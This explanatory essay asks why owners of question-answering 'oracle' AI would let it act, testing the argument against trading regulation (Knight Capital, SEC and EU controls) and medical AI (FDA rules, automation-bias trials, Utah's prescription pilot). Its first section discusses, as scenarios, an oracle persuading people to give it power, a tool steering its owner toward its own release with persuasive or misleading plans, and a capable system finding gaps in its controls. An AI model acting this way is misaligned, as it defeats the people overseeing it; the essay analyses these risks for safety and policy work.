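# Why the owners of an oracle AI would be tempted to let it act, and whether regulation can stop them

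## What an oracle AI is, and why its owner would want it to act

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system that only answers questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. It might design a drug without giving it to anyone, or name a share worth buying without placing the order. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry *Oracle AI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name.

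Researchers took up the idea as a possible answer to the dangers of very capable AI. A machine far more intelligent than people might pursue a badly chosen goal, and one precaution is to deny it the means to act. Stuart Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* gives another reason to prefer oracles. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build different values into a machine that acts, but they would all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays confined and answers accurately. Armstrong thought an oracle was safer than a system free to act, but he did not think confinement made a superintelligent system safe, since it could still talk people into giving it power.

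If an oracle gives good answers, its owner has strong reasons to let it act on them. The owner is whoever controls the system and decides what it may do, whether a developer, a firm that uses it, or a state. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy (2015) raised this difficulty in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* and concluded that oracles are "not by themselves a solution" to the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks.

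### Oracles, tools and agents

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) gives the usual definition of an oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The exception matters because an answer can lead people to do things they would not otherwise have done. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that "take no actions" could be surprisingly tricky to define correctly.

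Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes four types of advanced AI, including oracles. Katja Grace summarises them in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a post for an online reading group. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on its own, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. Grace points out that an AI doing an ordinary office job without supervision would count as a sovereign. A tool, according to a definition quoted by a reader under Grace's next post, *Superintelligence 16* (2014), is a system that its designers did not intend to show goal-directed behaviour.

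These types are not sharply distinct. Bostrom sees only a fine line between genies and sovereigns, and he notes that either could describe its actions before taking them. If the owner must approve each description, the system is close to being an oracle. Grace suggests sorting the types along two scales, one for how far a system acts on a set of preferences and one for how much say people keep in what it does. The less say people keep, the more autonomy the system has, meaning that it may decide and carry out more without human approval.

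In everyday use, a "tool" is software that computes and displays options but leaves a person to choose and act, which is a plainer sense than Bostrom's. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions in several steps, without approval for each one. Genies and sovereigns are both agents by this definition.

Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents by describing two programs of two steps each (Karnofsky 2012, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*). Both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. The tool then displays that action, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives that also scored well, while the agent carries the action out. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, leaving the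 driver free to change the settings or ignore the route. An agent in the fuller sense repeats the two steps, using the result of each action in the next calculation.

In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong illustrated the appeal of the tool version with a system whose task is to prevent human suffering. It comes up with two plans, one to kill everybody and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A person shown both plans can reject the first, but an agent that scored the first higher would carry it out.

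Karnofsky distinguished his tool from an oracle. He took the oracles in the existing literature to be agents with their own goals, locked in a box, while a tool would have no wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, nonetheless classed the tool as an oracle that makes plans and does not modify itself. The dispute matters little for the owner's temptation, because on either view a person comes between the system's answer and any action, and the owner can remove that person. Doing so turns a system that only answers into one that acts, which this report calls conversion.

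### The argument from the owner's incentive

Sotala and Yampolskiy make their case in a few paragraphs of a long survey. Its steps are these:

1. A system that acts serves its owner better than one that only answers.
2. Conversion is relatively easy.
3. Many owners will have a motive to convert.
4. So oracles are not by themselves a solution, even though they are safer than acting systems for as long as they stay oracles.

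They assert the second premise more than they argue for it. Karnofsky's two programs support it, though he offered them for the opposite purpose. He observed that in most modern software the calculation is separable from the step that follows it, so a programmer can set that step to "display", but this also means the programmer can set it to "execute". Bostrom's more general reason is that each of his four types could more or less emulate the others.

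How easily an oracle can be converted into an agent must still depend on what its answers contain. If it writes commands for other software, the owner needs only a program to run them. Armstrong considers an oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Its owner would have to ask a long series of questions to extract a usable plan. If an oracle designs bridges, its owner still needs builders to carry out the designs. Premise 2 therefore looks strongest where the action is digital, as in trading or running a computer network.

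On the third premise, Sotala and Yampolskiy name several sources of pressure, one of which is speed. In financial trading, algorithms already made decisions within fractions of a second, far too fast for a person to approve each one. Citing Human Rights Watch, they report that missile defence operators had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. The US military sought to move the operators of its robotic weapons from "in the loop", where a person must approve each action, to "on the loop", where a person watches and can intervene. Sotala and Yampolskiy predict more generally that autonomous systems will come to dominate any broad field that combines high stakes, opponents and a need to act quickly. They name corporate management and fraud detection as other possible examples.

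Owners also face pressure from rivals who have already delegated. An owner who would prefer that everyone kept their oracles passive may still let their own act, because staying passive alone means losing. Sotala and Yampolskiy call this an arms race, in which one may have little choice but to hand over more and more control. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, whose abstract appears in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, later extended the idea to society as a whole. They expect people to lose influence mainly because machines become more competitive than people in almost every role, which could happen even if no machine seeks power.

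Desperation can also tempt an owner to release an AI, even without a market or a competitor. Sotala and Yampolskiy, citing the economist James Miller, write that somebody close to death or losing a war might set even a dangerous AGI free. This would be rational for a person who cared mainly about surviving and thought a small chance of rescue better than near-certain death. Fines and prison sentences are less likely to offset this pressure than any other.

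Lastly, some designers might prefer advanced minds to have more freedom, for aesthetic or moral reasons, a motive the survey covers in a single sentence. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) keeps it as an ethical or philosophical motive and adds criminal and terrorist motives.

Ordinary firms and armies constantly face the need for speed and pressure from rivals, while the other motives would move only a few unusual owners. But even a few may be enough to undermine confinement. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, observed that confinement depends on builders wanting to confine their systems, and that a cautious group's success may be of limited benefit if another group later builds a system and deliberately frees it.

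Evidence bears differently on two claims here. The modest claim is that at least one owner will turn an oracle into an agent, and the more ambitious one is that owners in general are tempted to and mostly do. Step 4 needs only the modest claim, plus the assumption that one converted system could do great harm whatever the remaining oracles are used for. Sotala and Yampolskiy report Karnofsky's suggestion that the first team with a working tool could use it to become powerful enough to prevent anyone else from creating an AGI, which would defeat this assumption. I find this hard to rely on, because the team would be racing against rivals, and dropping human review looks most attractive in a race.

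### What a minute of human review costs

Suppose a firm spends nine minutes analyzing each decision and one minute on human review. Dropping the review would cut the total from ten minutes to nine, making decisions 1.11 times as fast. Few firms would give up a safeguard for such a small gain in speed.

Now suppose AI makes the analysis 100 times faster, cutting it to 5.4 seconds. The reviewer still takes 60 seconds, so a decision takes 65.4 seconds, and the review accounts for 92 per cent of it. Dropping the review would reduce the time to 5.4 seconds, a 12-fold speed-up.

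| Time for analysis | Decision with review | Decision without review | Speed-up from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540 s | 600 s | 540 s | 1.11 |
| 54 s | 114 s | 54 s | 2.11 |
| 5.4 s | 65.4 s | 5.4 s | 12.1 |
| 0.54 s | 60.54 s | 0.54 s | 112 |

The general rule is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a whole process becomes when one part of it speeds up. If a step takes up a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. Removing the step makes it 1/(1 − *f*) times faster. In the example, the review's share of the time rises from 0.10 to 0.92, and the speedup from removing it rises from 1.11 times to 12 times. If the owner keeps the reviewer, each decision takes at least 60 seconds however fast the analysis becomes, so the firm can never work more than ten times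 as fast as it did at the start.

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, applied the law to human overseers in this way: if a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, the algorithm can never run more than twice as fast with that person in place. The better the AI gets, the more the owner gains by removing the human, and at some point the owner may accept an AI that is worse in other respects. (Gwern also holds that systems which act learn to answer better, a claim that the history of chatbots tests.)

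The firm could hire more reviewers. At 5.4 seconds per analysis, the machine produces about 667 results an hour and one person can review 60, so a dozen reviewers would keep up. But each decision would still take 65.4 seconds. The extra minute is harmless for a bank that approves loans, which only has to consider the reviewers' wages, but hiring more reviewers would not help a trader whose competitors respond in milliseconds.

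The human is not always the slow part. One reader of Grace's post on tools objected that people are fast at some things, and that early AGIs might need vast supercomputers. Such systems would be in the top row of the table, where dropping the review gains almost nothing. The objection about timing is fair, but it weakens as the analysis gets faster.

The larger omission is the value of the review itself. Suppose the reviewer catches one mistake in every thousand decisions, and each mistake would cost the firm $10,000. The review is then worth $10 per decision, and a sensible owner keeps it as long as the delay and the wages cost less than that. Better AI can also reduce the value of the review. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Through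 the late 1990s and early 2000s human players handed most of the play to the programs, but still added a great deal by choosing among the moves the programs suggested. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, victories came increasingly from human errors that the opposing program could exploit, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

Such a calculation handles rare disasters poorly. Grace notes that oversight may cost little compared with the value of avoiding a catastrophe and still cost too much for a supervised system to compete, especially when it mostly guards against unlikely but terrible outcomes. A firm sees the delay its reviewers cause every day but may go years without seeing their benefit. If the disaster would mainly harm other people, the firm has even less reason to pay to prevent it. This seems to me the best reason to think that the owner's judgement will not be enough and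 that regulation is needed.

### Whether the system itself would recommend conversion

A different argument often accompanies this one. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong considers an owner who asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources the owner controls. Those resources include the AI itself, which is intelligent, uniquely effective at what it does, and perhaps able to improve itself. For almost any goal, then, the best available plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan need not say so openly. The conversion could be a side effect, or the plan could lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

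Several readers answered that a tool does nothing by default, and that if told to find a plan and stop, it will stop. Armstrong replied that the plan it suggests before stopping could still be one that creates an agent.

A stronger reply is that a system which schemes for its own conversion is already an agent. To steer its owner towards releasing it, the system would have to choose its words over several steps for their effect on the world, to serve a goal. Grace distinguishes between a program that searches for a plan a person could follow and one that searches for the words that would bring about the result if a person read them. Only the second kind of search would favour persuasive or misleading text. Armstrong's version with deception is therefore a warning about agents that look like tools.

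This reply does not refute his milder version. A perfectly passive planner might suggest "automate the execution of this plan" simply because that option takes the fewest resources. But somebody would still have to read and accept the suggestion, so the outcome depends on the owner's incentive. That incentive would be the same even if the system wanted nothing.

### What would count against the argument

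Gwern concedes that legal regulation and fear of very bad outcomes "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, but adds that the pressure to adopt them will always be there. Stated that way, the claim is nearly untestable, because pressure can exist without ever showing in what people do, which is easier to check.

Owners who kept a profitable oracle passive for years would be one kind of contrary evidence. Their example would carry much weight only if they could technically have turned the oracle into a system that acts, rivals were offering such systems, and staying passive meant giving up real money. If an oracle stays passive because nobody knows how to connect it to anything, its passivity isn't evidence about temptation. Even a good example would count only against the ambitious claim, because one owner's restraint does not stop another from converting an oracle.

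The other kind would be rules that hold. Sotala and Yampolskiy listed regulation, alongside oracles, among the most promising proposals for the medium term, and noted that many technologies have been successfully regulated internationally. But they warned that a single country that refused to cooperate might be enough for a catastrophe, and that rules might fail if developers followed their letter while regarding them as a nuisance. Here, a rule holds if it keeps a human decision in place while the pressure to remove it continues, and a person who approves whatever the machine recommends is not making a decision. Eight cases test the argument by this standard, from automated trading, where fractions of a second are worth money, to free agent software, where one owner's restraint cannot bind other owners.

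## Automated trading: autonomy permitted, with controls on every order

Financial trading was Sotala and Yampolskiy's first example of a field that moves too fast for humans to approve each decision. Regulators in the United States and the European Union have had years to respond to owners who delegate trading decisions to machines. They allow it, but require firms to run automatic checks on every order.

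### From advising traders to placing orders

A trading program that works as an oracle leaves a trader to decide how many shares to buy and at what price. Programs can take over those decisions in stages. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the EU's technical standard for such trading, distinguishes two kinds of algorithm. An execution algorithm starts from a person's decision, say to buy a million shares, and chooses the timing, size and price of the smaller orders that carry it out. An investment decision algorithm chooses what to buy or sell. When a firm links the two, no person needs to act between the analysis and the trade.

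By 2010 some brokers were also letting hedge funds and other customers trade under the broker's identification code with little or no involvement by the broker. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described the practice in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Some customers sent their orders straight to the exchange, bypassing the broker's systems. In the extreme arrangement, called "naked" access, nobody checked the orders beforehand, and the broker might not know what customers were trading under its code.

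Algorithms were by then routing orders in milliseconds or microseconds, and the SEC noted that they could place more than 1,000 orders a second. At that rate, 60,000 more orders would be waiting by the time a reviewer had spent one minute on the first. Extra reviewers could clear the queue, but each order would still be delayed by the minute its own review took, as the Amdahl calculation showed.

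In trading, waiting for a person's approval costs money. Suppose two firms are each offering to sell a share for $20 when news arrives that makes it worth $20.10. The automated firm withdraws its offer at once. The other firm has to wait for approval, and meanwhile a faster trader buys its share at the old price. When the slower firm spots a bargain, someone else has usually taken it by the time the order is approved. It loses to its rival even if its analysis is equally good. An investor who plans to hold shares for ten years loses little from a minute's delay, though even that investor may want an algorithm to split up a large order.

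The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, wrote in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that professional trading without computer algorithms "can be considered an exception nowadays". This is ESMA's judgement rather than a statistic, and it rests on a broad definition. EU law treats trading as algorithmic once a program sets any one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a trader must approve the order before it goes out. The remark therefore shows that purely human trading has become rare, but not how many firms have dropped human approval.

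The EU's rules on algorithmic trading do not cover an algorithm that only tells a trader about an opportunity, as long as no algorithm executes the trade either. A firm could therefore avoid most of the rules' testing and monitoring duties by keeping its program as an oracle, but few professional firms seem to have thought this worth doing. This is fairly good evidence that owners in general give up a passive system when acting is more profitable, at least where speed is worth money.

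### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Americas was a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail how one of Knight's systems ran out of control. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The system was a router that took in a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had filled the customer's order. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg would still work.

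In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the launch of a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. It wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but one technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

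From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 e-mails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because nothing was counting the shares it had already traded.

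In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Other investors were affected too, as Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume in 37 of the stocks while their prices moved by more than 10 per cent.

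Senior staff were on the loop throughout. At the opening they saw a large position building in one account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop new orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

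The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC (2013) said the $12 million penalty was its first enforcement action under a rule that had been in force for about a year when the router failed.

Gwern cites Knight as a natural result of the pressure for speed. He argues that a high-frequency firm cannot keep many people involved in its trading and stay profitable, so when something goes wrong, people may struggle to find the problem before the losses mount. Knight's 45 minutes of faulty trading support his point. But Knight did not need a person to approve each order. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the event, and such a check would not have delayed any trades. It also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the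 orders leaving the router with those entering it, which a computer could have done.

Self-interest was a weak safeguard here. Knight had neglected these cheap precautions although, as the system's owner, it bore most of the loss. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that one system without asking whether its others could send mistaken orders.

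### What the rules require

Knight broke the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. The SEC had worried about this kind of accident. It imagined an algorithm that malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the firm takes two minutes to notice, it has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), therefore requires brokers to check orders before they trade. A broker must have controls designed to reject any order that would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that have an implausible price or size or look like duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must run these controls itself, which ended naked access. It must review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that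 they comply with the rule.

In the EU, Article 17 of the financial markets directive MiFID II also regulates automated trading, and a European Commission technical standard sets out the details. A firm must test its algorithms away from the live market. Before it deploys one, it must limit how many securities the algorithm can trade, how many exchanges it can trade on, and the size of the positions it can build. The firm must also have controls that block orders with an abnormal price, value or volume, and that cap the number of messages it can send to an exchange.

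The standard also requires a "kill functionality" that lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. ESMA (2017) called this essential when an algorithm is not behaving as expected. It would have only partly helped Knight, whose losses came from trades that had already gone through. A requirement better suited to that accident is that the trading system must shut down automatically after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

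Neither set of rules forbids a program to trade without approval. The EU standard instead reserves other decisions and duties for people:

| Situation | What people must do |
|---|---|
| A new or substantially changed algorithm is ready for use | A person designated by senior management authorises it |
| The algorithm is trading | The trader in charge and independent risk staff monitor it, with alerts within five seconds of a problem |
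| The algorithm has reached its limit on repeated executions | A designated member of staff decides whether to re-enable it |
| The firm wants to send an order that its controls have blocked | Risk staff verify the order and a designated person authorises it, as a temporary exception |

If a rule holds only when it keeps a human decision in place, these rules cannot count as holding for individual trades, because they never required a human decision there. Regulators conceded those decisions to the algorithms and asked for human ones where a delay does little harm, such as before an algorithm goes live. They also gave firms no legal reason to employ someone just to approve orders without checking them. ESMA treats trading as algorithmic even when a trader authorises each order, because the algorithm has still set the order's terms, so the controls still apply.

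The rules also ease the competitive pressure to skip safeguards. A firm that adopted a slow safeguard alone would lose business to firms without one, but every broker with access to US exchanges has to check its orders in advance, so none can lawfully gain an advantage by skipping the check. The check also adds little delay, because a computer performs it.

### Why regulators can enforce them

An order can reach a US exchange only through a broker or dealer, which is legally responsible for everything traded under its code. Under the EU standard, a firm that gives clients direct access to an exchange must similarly pass their orders through its own controls, and only that firm may set the limits. If a company outside the EU supplies the algorithm, ESMA holds the EU firm that uses it solely responsible. Regulators can therefore supervise a limited number of licensed firms without having to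 find everyone who writes a trading program. The law leaves the program free to make trading decisions, but each one must pass through a licensed firm's controls to take effect.

Records make it possible to assign blame after something goes wrong. Under the European Commission's standard, a firm must be able to trace each order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client, and must record who made and who approved each material change to its software. Exchanges also use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply, and a firm's monitoring systems must alert staff when one of its algorithms triggers one.

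It is less certain how well the rules prevent accidents. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that its controls satisfied the Market Access Rule, and five months before the failure its chief executive had signed a certificate, which turned out to be badly worded. The later penalty was less than 3 per cent of the loss, so the loss probably did more to frighten other firms. In Europe, Nordic markets suffered a flash crash (a sudden, brief collapse in prices) in 2022, five years after the EU had published its standard. ESMA and national regulators followed this up in 2024 and found that most firms had built in pre-trade controls, but that their practices often differed and were "not always robust".

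Checks on single firms may also fail to prevent a crash, because many programs reacting to one another could cause one while every firm stayed within its own limits. In the US flash crash of 6 May 2010, prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes and soon recovered. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite it as a case in which rapid automated trading contributed to the harm.

### What ESMA said about AI in 2026

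ESMA published its briefing on 26 February 2026, citing the extended use of artificial intelligence in trading as its reason for covering the subject (ESMA, 2026). The guidance is not binding, and it discusses AI in general without naming AI agents. ESMA acknowledges that AI can make autonomous decisions "on the fly" and that neither MiFID II nor the technical standard specifically addresses it. It expects national regulators to check how firms account for AI in their already required yearly self-assessments, and firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It does not propose a ban or a return to human approval.

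ESMA's main technical concern is gradual change. A firm has to retest an algorithm after any material change, and ESMA suggests that retraining a machine-learning component may count as one. But a series of small recalibrations could add up to a material change without ever triggering a test. The EU's general law on AI adds little for now because it does not class AI-based algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, though the list of high-risk uses is open to yearly review.

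ESMA also wants "hard blocks", limits that traders cannot override on their own authority. It wants firms to apply their limits to both the original order and any pieces it is split into, so that traders cannot get round a block by splitting a forbidden order into smaller ones. ESMA had human traders in mind, but a program that searches widely for ways to reach a target might discover the same trick.

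### Autonomous but tightly limited

People who build trading programs have a reasonable objection to treating them as a warning. These programs are among the most autonomous software in use, yet they can only submit, change or cancel orders, within limits that someone else has set. There are many levels of autonomy between only giving advice and being free to do anything, and owners could give a system more autonomy gradually as it proves reliable.

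Most of Sotala and Yampolskiy's argument survives the objection. Trading firms did hand over the decision to act, for the predicted reasons. But the objection weakens the claim that turning an oracle into an agent leads to disaster. A system's abilities can be restricted even when people approve less of what it does, and regulators tightened such restrictions while trading firms relaxed human approval. An owner who lets an oracle act need not end up with an unrestricted agent.

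But a short list of permitted actions is not enough. Knight's router only sent orders, and most of them would have looked ordinary individually. The damage came from their number, so limits on totals matter as much as limits on each order. Such limits are easy to write for trading because every order has a price and a quantity, and a firm can decide in advance how much capital it will risk.

A general-purpose AI system that manages a department would be much harder to limit in this way. It might write to customers, negotiate contracts, choose whom to hire and produce software. A spending cap would catch an overpriced contract, but no numerical limit would catch a misleading letter or a program with a hidden flaw. Testing would also be harder. The EU standard's yearly stress test requires a firm to run its trading algorithms at twice its recent peak trading volume, but nobody can list in advance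 the situations that a general-purpose system will meet.

Knight's router also could not look for gaps in the controls around it. A capable system pursuing a goal might find one, so a limit that is adequate for a simple program could fail against it. Few of a general system's actions would have to pass through a licensed firm with a legal duty to stop the bad ones, which would make this kind of control harder to apply, especially to free agent software.

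## Medical software: a legal line between advising and deciding

In medicine, unlike trading, US law still reserves many decisions for people even where software could make them. State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe drugs, as the Associated Press noted in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*. Another federal law exempts some software from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it only advises a doctor who can check the advice. The owner's incentive to let software decide also differs from trading. Few prescriptions are worth more for arriving a second earlier, but software that prescribes could save doctors' time, which is expensive and in many places scarce.

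### The test for software that advises

The FDA regulates medical devices, and software can count as a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some software out of that category. The law firms Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), and Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), describe the test, which is now section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software escapes the definition of a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

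1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

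A program that recommends a drug for high blood pressure might show the doctor the patient's readings, the kidney tests and the guideline it applied, so that the doctor can follow the reasoning and disagree with it. If it shows only the name of the drug, it fails the fourth condition. A program that sends the prescription straight to a pharmacy fails the third, because it is no longer advising a professional.

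Software that fails the test is still legal, but it counts as a device, and its maker may need the FDA's permission to sell it. This gives an owner some reason to keep an oracle advising rather than deciding. EU trading rules offer a similar advantage to programs that only advise, but few trading firms seem to have wanted it.

The fourth condition also has a gap. It requires only that the software let a doctor review its reasoning, so the software stays exempt even if the doctor never looks.

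The FDA revised its interpretation of the test on 6 January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation where a list of options was possible. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote. Under the new guidance, the agency will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said he wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, thought it unusual that the agency had made such changes without asking for public comment.

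Cooley called the update incremental, and the fourth condition remains because only Congress can remove it. But the change bears on how doctors review advice, because a doctor who sees one answer can accept it with a click, without comparing options as they must when choosing from a list.

### Approving without checking

Sotala and Yampolskiy illustrated rubber-stamping, or approving a machine's advice without checking it, with APACHE, an expert system that advises doctors in intensive care. They cited Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn, who feared that as doctors came to trust APACHE, they would follow its advice routinely and find it harder to challenge, until the advice could in effect dictate clinical decisions. This could happen without any change to the software or the law, while APACHE was still formally an oracle and a doctor still signed every order.

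Experimenters have since measured how often doctors follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how likely mammograms were to show cancer, using a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. After ten practice images with correct suggestions, the radiologists rated 40 more, including 12 for which the researchers had deliberately suggested the wrong rating.

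| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more often than not when the suggestion was wrong.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training in AI protects doctors from being misled by its errors. Their randomized trial gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed such training. Half could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 85 per cent in the first group and 73 per cent in the second. The trial was small, but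 its doctors knew that chatbots make mistakes and were free to ignore the advice.

The FDA's fourth condition assumes that a doctor who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when it is bad. Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They showed 457 US clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73 per cent. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls could have been chance. Software that reads X-rays would not qualify for the exemption, and a highlighted image is a poor explanation compared with a cited guideline. Still, the result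 casts doubt on any rule that relies on explanations to keep doctors alert, and on the EU's duty of human oversight, which also depends on people noticing errors.

None of these doctors was treating a real patient or risking a lawsuit, which may have made them careless. But the researchers planted errors in a large share of the cases. A doctor who reviews a system that is right 99 times in 100 has less reason to stay alert and usually has less time.

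### When the AI scores better alone

Other trials have compared doctors who use AI with the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo, Hom and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients' care. This time GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 6.5 points, to about the level it reached alone.

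An owner who wants to remove the doctor can cite both kinds of experiment. If doctors accept wrong advice, their review stops few errors, and if they also reject right advice, it adds new ones. The owner can then argue that the review isn't worth its cost or the delay to treatment.

The argument moves too quickly from written cases to real patients. In a written case, somebody has already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and left out most of the irrelevant ones. A real patient may forget to mention a drug or describe a symptom misleadingly, and a doctor in the room might notice. In the 2024 trial, the researchers also wrote the prompts for GPT-4 when it worked alone, so its score partly reflects their skill. Average scores are also a poor measure of rare, severe mistakes, which are the main reason to have a reviewer. The results are at least as good an argument for changing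 how doctors review as for removing their review. For example, doctors could be required to record an opinion before seeing the machine's.

Doctronic, an American health start-up, is an example of this argument. In July 2025 it released a study comparing its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of cases, and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2 per cent. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), these figures convinced the founders that their system could safely renew prescriptions, and they impressed officials in Utah. But the company was studying its own product, and it didn't test prescription renewals. Agreement with a clinician also doesn't show whether the patient got better.

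### Utah's experiment with prescriptions

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it suspend state rules for companies that want to test AI products, if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. In October 2025 the office and the state's licensing division signed a 12-month contract with Doctronic, extendable once by up to a year. The office published it as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

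Doctronic already ran a chatbot that answered health questions and offered users a video visit with a doctor for $39. Under the contract, its AI can also authorise prescription renewals. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares this with pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It must send complicated cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one.

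The AI may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances. The contract lists 192 permitted drugs, including vitamin D, blood thinners such as apixaban, and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. Trading algorithms work within comparable limits.

Doctors' involvement is supposed to shrink in three phases. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a similar pilot that a second company, Nolla Health, began in October 2026. Nolla's AI goes further than Doctronic's because it can write a patient's first prescription for a drug, though only for eight acne treatments applied to the skin.

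| Doctor's role | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Reviews every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Reviews a monthly sample | 5–10% of renewals | At least 10% of prescriptions |

Only the top row has a person in the loop. In the other rows, a doctor may discover a mistake only after the patient has taken the drug.

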